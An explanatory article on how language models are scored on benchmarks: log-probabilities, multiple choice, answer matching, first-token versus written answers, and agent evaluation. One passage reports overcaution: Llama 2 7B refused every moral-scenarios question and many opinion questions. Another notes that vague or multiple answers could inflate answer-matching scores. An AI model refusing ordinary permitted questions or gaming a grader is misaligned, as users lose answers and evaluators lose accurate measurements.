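The log-probability of a supplied solution doesn't test whether a model can recover from its own errors. Suppose model A makes a mistake on 10% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, while model B makes a mistake on 5% of steps and never corrects any. If each step of a supplied 20-step solution has a probability of 0.90 under A and 0.95 under B, their log-probabilities are −2.1 and −1.0, so B scores higher. When the models write their own 20-step solutions, A leaves an uncorrected mistake on 1%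 of steps and finishes 82% of problems without one, compared with 36% for B.

Log-probability scores fail to measure self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, because the model predicts each token of a correct reference solution and never has to continue from its own wrong answers.

### What commercial services return

Scoring a reference answer requires the model's probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, but commercial services have tended to offer less than this. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Google's Vertex AI service would return the probability of each token the model wrote and of its top alternatives. These probabilities can be enough to compare the answer letters A to D if all four are among the alternatives, but not to score a worked solution that the model didn't write.

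lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend*, a documentation page for the Evaluation Harness, explains what this means in practice. The library can run log-likelihood and multiple-choice tasks such as MMLU only through completion interfaces, which continue a supplied text. It can't run them through chat interfaces.

By October 2026, even the limited form was disappearing from leading models:

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.
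- **Google.** When J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, a respondent answered that this was intended for all 3.x models. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.
- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for programs written to use OpenAI's service. It accepts a request for log-probabilities and ignores it.

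Even APIs that offer log-probabilities can be unreliable in returning them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that requesting two or more alternatives per token from GPT-5.2 caused a server error, while GPT-5.1 returned up to five.

Evaluators can still run open models themselves and read every probability. As a result, some comparisons score open and closed models differently. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), for example, tests models on advanced mathematics with three options per question. It ranks the options by log-likelihood for open models but uses written answers for closed ones, because their probabilities are unavailable. If a closed model scores five points higher than an open one, some of the difference may come from the scoring method.

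### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions on a four-option test. If it guesses on the rest, it scores 55% on average, and rescaling the score so that chance counts as zero recovers the 40%. If it can also rule out two wrong options on every question it doesn't know, it scores 70% on average, which rescales to 60%. Ruling out options can take knowledge, but it doesn't help a user who asks a question without supplying answer options.

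A model can sometimes identify the correct answer from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Accuracy without the question |
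|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, which was supposed to make it harder than MMLU. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong options, and they seem to be easy to recognize. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag meant to reduce such problems, but the correct answer was even easier to guess from its options than from those of HellaSwag, where accuracy was 87%.

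The experiment shows that the clues exist, but it doesn't show that models rely on them. Without the special training, the same Qwen3 model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that is also given the question may not need the clues.

To find out how much the format matters in practice, Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems in MATH in its own words. A rule-based program checked the answers. They then graded the model in several other ways and compared the verdicts problem by problem, using Scott's $\pi$:

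$$\pi=\frac{A-A_{\text{chance}}}{1-A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$A$ is the share of problems on which two graders agree, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Grading method | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of each option's text, with no options in the prompt | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
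| Multiple choice, with the model judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B comparing the written answer with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 comparing the written answer with a reference | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the rule-based program, multiple choice gave credit for a problem the model couldn't solve in its own words. Judging each option separately gave a realistic average, about 50% compared with 52% for answer matching. But this method agreed with the program on only about 72% of problems ($\pi$ = 0.43), so a score can be accurate for the whole benchmark even when more than a quarter of the questions are scored wrongly.

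### The likeliest letter and the written answer

Multiple-choice accuracy can also differ from the accuracy of the answers a model gives in conversation. Evaluators who score a chat model by letter often compare the letters' probabilities only at the first token of its reply. If the reply is likely to start with a word such as "Sure", the letters together have very little probability at that token, and the most probable letter may not match the answer the model goes on to give.

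*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on six chat models. The table shows the MMLU results for five of them.

| Model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
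| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Llama 2, the mismatch between the first token and the written answer shrinks as the models grow, which makes the first-token scaling curve steeper. From the smallest to the largest model, accuracy rises by 19.0 points when scored by the first token but only 14.6 points when scored by the written answer. About 4 points of the apparent improvement come from the first token becoming a better predictor of the written answer.

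Two scoring methods can give similar accuracies even when they disagree on many questions. Mistral 7B's two scores are less than a percentage point apart, although its letter and written answer differ on 15% of questions. On those questions, the letter is right about as often as the written answer, so the overall scores are close.

Small changes to the prompt greatly changed which letter the first-token method gave as the answer. In a test with opinion questions, Wang and colleagues included a made-up example that ended in "Answer: C". The first-token method then gave C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. When they instead instructed the model to start with a single letter, the first-token method gave C only 32% of the time.

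They also asked each opinion question ten times with the options in a different order. For five of the six models, the written answers changed less than the first-token choices did. Some of this consistency may come from refusals, which don't depend on the order of the options. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer up to half of the opinion questions. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except for Mistral, whose first-token choices and written answers mostly matched and were about equally robust.

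The two scores can differ completely when a model refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero, although the first-token method still produced a letter for each question. Those letters may be better evidence of what the model knows, but a user would have seen the refusals.

### Grading what the model writes

Evaluators who score generated text first have to identify the answer in it. Wang and colleagues labeled replies to the opinion questions by hand and tested several ways of identifying the chosen option. Searching for matching text was right 55% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was right 72% of the time with four examples in its prompt, and 99% of the time after training on about 1,000 labeled replies.

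Extraction errors can create a jump in a scaling curve. Suppose a small and a large model both answer 60% of questions correctly, but the grading program can extract answers from only 10% of the small model's replies and 95% of the large model's. If format and correctness are unrelated, their scores are 6% and 57%. The large model has only learned to present its answers in the expected format, but the curve appears to show a new ability.

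Exact match also rejects correct paraphrases, such as "United States" when the reference is "USA". Answer matching, used for the last two rows of the MATH table, handles paraphrases by showing a second model the question and asking whether the written answer means the same thing as the reference. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem, which is probably why a model with 1.7 billion parameters could do so well.

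Chandak and colleagues also tested answer matching on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. People checked 800 written answers from four leading models. On questions that were clear without the options and had a single correct answer, recent matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

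Switching from multiple choice to answer matching changed the ranking of several models. Answer matching cost no more on average across 17 models, because the models wrote longer replies when given the options. They tended to solve the problem first, then return to it if their answer wasn't among the options.

Answer matching has limits. More than half of the original questions were dropped because they were too vague without their options or had several possible answers, and the rest leaned toward science and mathematics. The study didn't test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague replies or several answers at once. It therefore suggests reporting multiple-choice results as well, so that a score that is unusually high only on answer matching would raise suspicion.

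Written answers also depend on the prompt and the sampling settings, which evaluators can't always control. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide tells developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings for reasoning efforts other than "none". An evaluator of GPT-6 Astra therefore can't request greedy decoding or measure how the pass rate changes with temperature at those efforts.

Scores near 100% give as little information as scores near zero, even with a perfect grader. A model that answers all 200 questions on a test correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

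When strong models score near the top of a benchmark, a harder format can leave room to tell them apart again. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that could be answered without the options, answer matching lowered scores by more than 20 points, and the best model in the 2025 study scored about 60%.

### Reasoning models and agents

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer $y$ depends on every chain of reasoning $r$ it might write:

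$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r).$$

Scoring the answer's probability immediately after the question doesn't measure how well the model does when it can reason first. A model might give the correct product of two long numbers a probability of 0.001 if it has to answer at once, but get it right 95% of the time after working it out. Chandak and colleagues suggest this may be why the likelihood of the options' texts agreed poorly with the model's written answers on MATH.

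Nobody can add up all possible chains of reasoning, so evaluators have to sample some. They could then read the correct answer's probability after each chain and average the results, which would be steadier than marking each attempt right or wrong. They must average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose nine chains lead to the correct answer with a probability close to 1, and a tenth leads to it with a probability of one in a million. The average probability is 0.90, and its natural logarithm is −0.11. The average of the ten logarithms is −1.38, which corresponds to a success rate of only 25%. This method still requires the model to generate the reasoning first, and the evaluator needs access to probabilities that leading services don't provide.

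An agent's task may have no suitable reference text. An agent that fixes a bug searches files, edits some of them, runs tests and reads the error messages, and what it reads next depends on what it has just done. An expert's record of the same task shows one way to fix the bug, and an agent that fixes it another way may give that record a low probability. Patel and colleagues' expert-solution scores predict results on reasoning benchmarks, but the researchers haven't tested them on agents.

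Answer matching doesn't solve this problem, because many different programs or proofs can be correct. Chandak and colleagues recommend running code to check it, or having a model grade open-ended work against a list of criteria. Checking a result directly can be easier than comparing it with a reference. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can quickly check for the loop, but deciding whether the network has the same structure as a reference network can be very hard when both are large.

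Tests can also miss bugs, and graders can misapply their criteria. An agent's score depends on its tools and time limit as well as the model, so it measures the whole system. That is often what users want to know, but it makes it harder to tell whether a better result came from a better model or better tools.

### The metrics compared

The best choice depends on how often the model succeeds, what the evaluator can access, and whether the task has a single correct answer.

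| Metric | What it needs | Where it is informative | Main fault | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer log-probability, bits per byte | Token probabilities and a reference text | Even where models almost never succeed | Depends on the wording of one text | Tracking small models and comparing their training data |
| Choice-normalized probability, Brier score | Token probabilities for every option | Once models start to tell the options apart | Can change because of the wrong options or the model's confidence | Detecting gradual progress on multiple-choice tests |
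| Multiple-choice accuracy | Option probabilities or a written choice | Between chance and a near-perfect score | Gives credit for guessing, elimination and clues in the options | Quick, cheap tests of knowledge |
| Exact match | A written answer, a reference and an extraction rule | When models get some questions right and some wrong | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Numbers and other short answers with a fixed form |
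| Answer matching | A written answer, a reference and a second model | When models get some questions right and some wrong | Needs specific questions and a matcher that is hard to fool | Open questions with one short answer |
| Pass rate, pass@k | Many attempts and a reliable check of each result | From rare successes to rare failures, if the budget allows | High cost, and errors in the check | Code, long reasoning and agents |
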